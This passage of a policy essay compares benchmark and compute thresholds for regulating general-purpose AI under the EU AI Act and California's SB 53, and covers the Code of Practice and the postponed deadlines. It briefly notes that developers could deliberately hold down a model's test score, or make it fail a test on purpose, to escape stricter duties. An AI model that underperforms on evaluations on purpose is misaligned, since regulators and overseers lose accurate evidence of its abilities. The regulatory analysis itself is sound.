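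The plan would exempt any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a figure it gives only as an illustration, to save small developers the expense of testing. A developer could then avoid the stricter duties by holding down just one score. Hobbhahn and colleagues answer that a bad public score would hurt the developer's reputation, and they suggest hidden tests and a ban on training with the test questions.

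In a companion study, Vanschoren proposes adding safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output, because capability alone doesn't determine whether a model is dangerous. The Commission has adopted neither proposal as its position.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to Vanschoren, its third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security. That draft required developers to always assess four risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

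The final code, published in July 2025, keeps those four risks and calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of each. Benchmarks are one acceptable method, along with uplift trials and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Signatories must draw out a model's abilities fully enough that the results don't understate them, and they generally have to bring in independent evaluators. The code sets no common pass mark, and each company defines its own risk levels, as Anthropic did with its cut-off on the virology test. Saturation can therefore make a company's evidence useless even though the company hasn't breached any numerical limit in the law.

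### The calendar and why it moved

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If five developers each released a model every six weeks, the unit would have less than one person-year for each model.

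The EU changed the dates for the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act defines these systems by what people use them for, such as hiring, education or biometric identification.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
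| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* dates the Commission's proposal to November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of the EU, lawmakers gave the new dates the "utmost priority" because the old ones were about to take effect. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, nine days before the first of the old dates.

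Recital 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the official reasons for the postponement. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities and procedures for checking compliance, which made the burden heavier than expected. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) likewise attributes the postponement to the need to have standards and support measures in place. Neither explanation mentions a benchmark, a time horizon or a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

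Evidence about AI did influence another part of the package. Recital 10 cites the widespread use of AI to make non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material as grounds for a new prohibition. Lawmakers were responding to harm that had already happened, so they didn't need benchmarks to predict it.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". That seems right about the dates, but a faster or slower trend in capability scores would not have produced the missing standards any sooner. It could have been a reason to move the dates for general-purpose models, which stayed the same.

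### California's higher line

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses the threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended for Europe. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the computation for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state.

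Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. The revenue test also exempts a small company that rents enough computing power to train one very large model, even though that model may be as dangerous as a big company's.

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the law's definitions are still appropriate, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple each definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over benchmark scores. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new act of parliament, but Article 51 sets no deadline for reviewing it.

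### The case for compute and the case against

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. It correlates with ability and risk, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A developer can make a model fail a test on purpose, but can reduce training compute only by training less, which usually makes the model worse.

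Industry has a more practical reason to prefer a compute threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports using compute "for now" because benchmarks saturate and change too quickly to give companies legal certainty. It also calls for a capability test as an alternative, which would help a company whose model used a lot of compute but isn't very capable.

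The think tank CERRE (2025) objects that a single number is a poor fit for a law meant to be technology-neutral. A more serious weakness, which Erben and colleagues acknowledge, is that compute predicts average performance across many tasks much better than performance on any one of them. Regulators worry about particular abilities, such as breaking into networks or growing viruses. A small model trained for one of these could stay far below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the Commission would have to notice it and designate it individually.

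Compute therefore works better for choosing which models to test than for measuring how dangerous they are. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the Commission three to four weeks before training begins. If training takes two to four months, the Commission would have roughly three to five months before it had a finished model to evaluate, barely as long as AISI needed to build its hardest cyber range.
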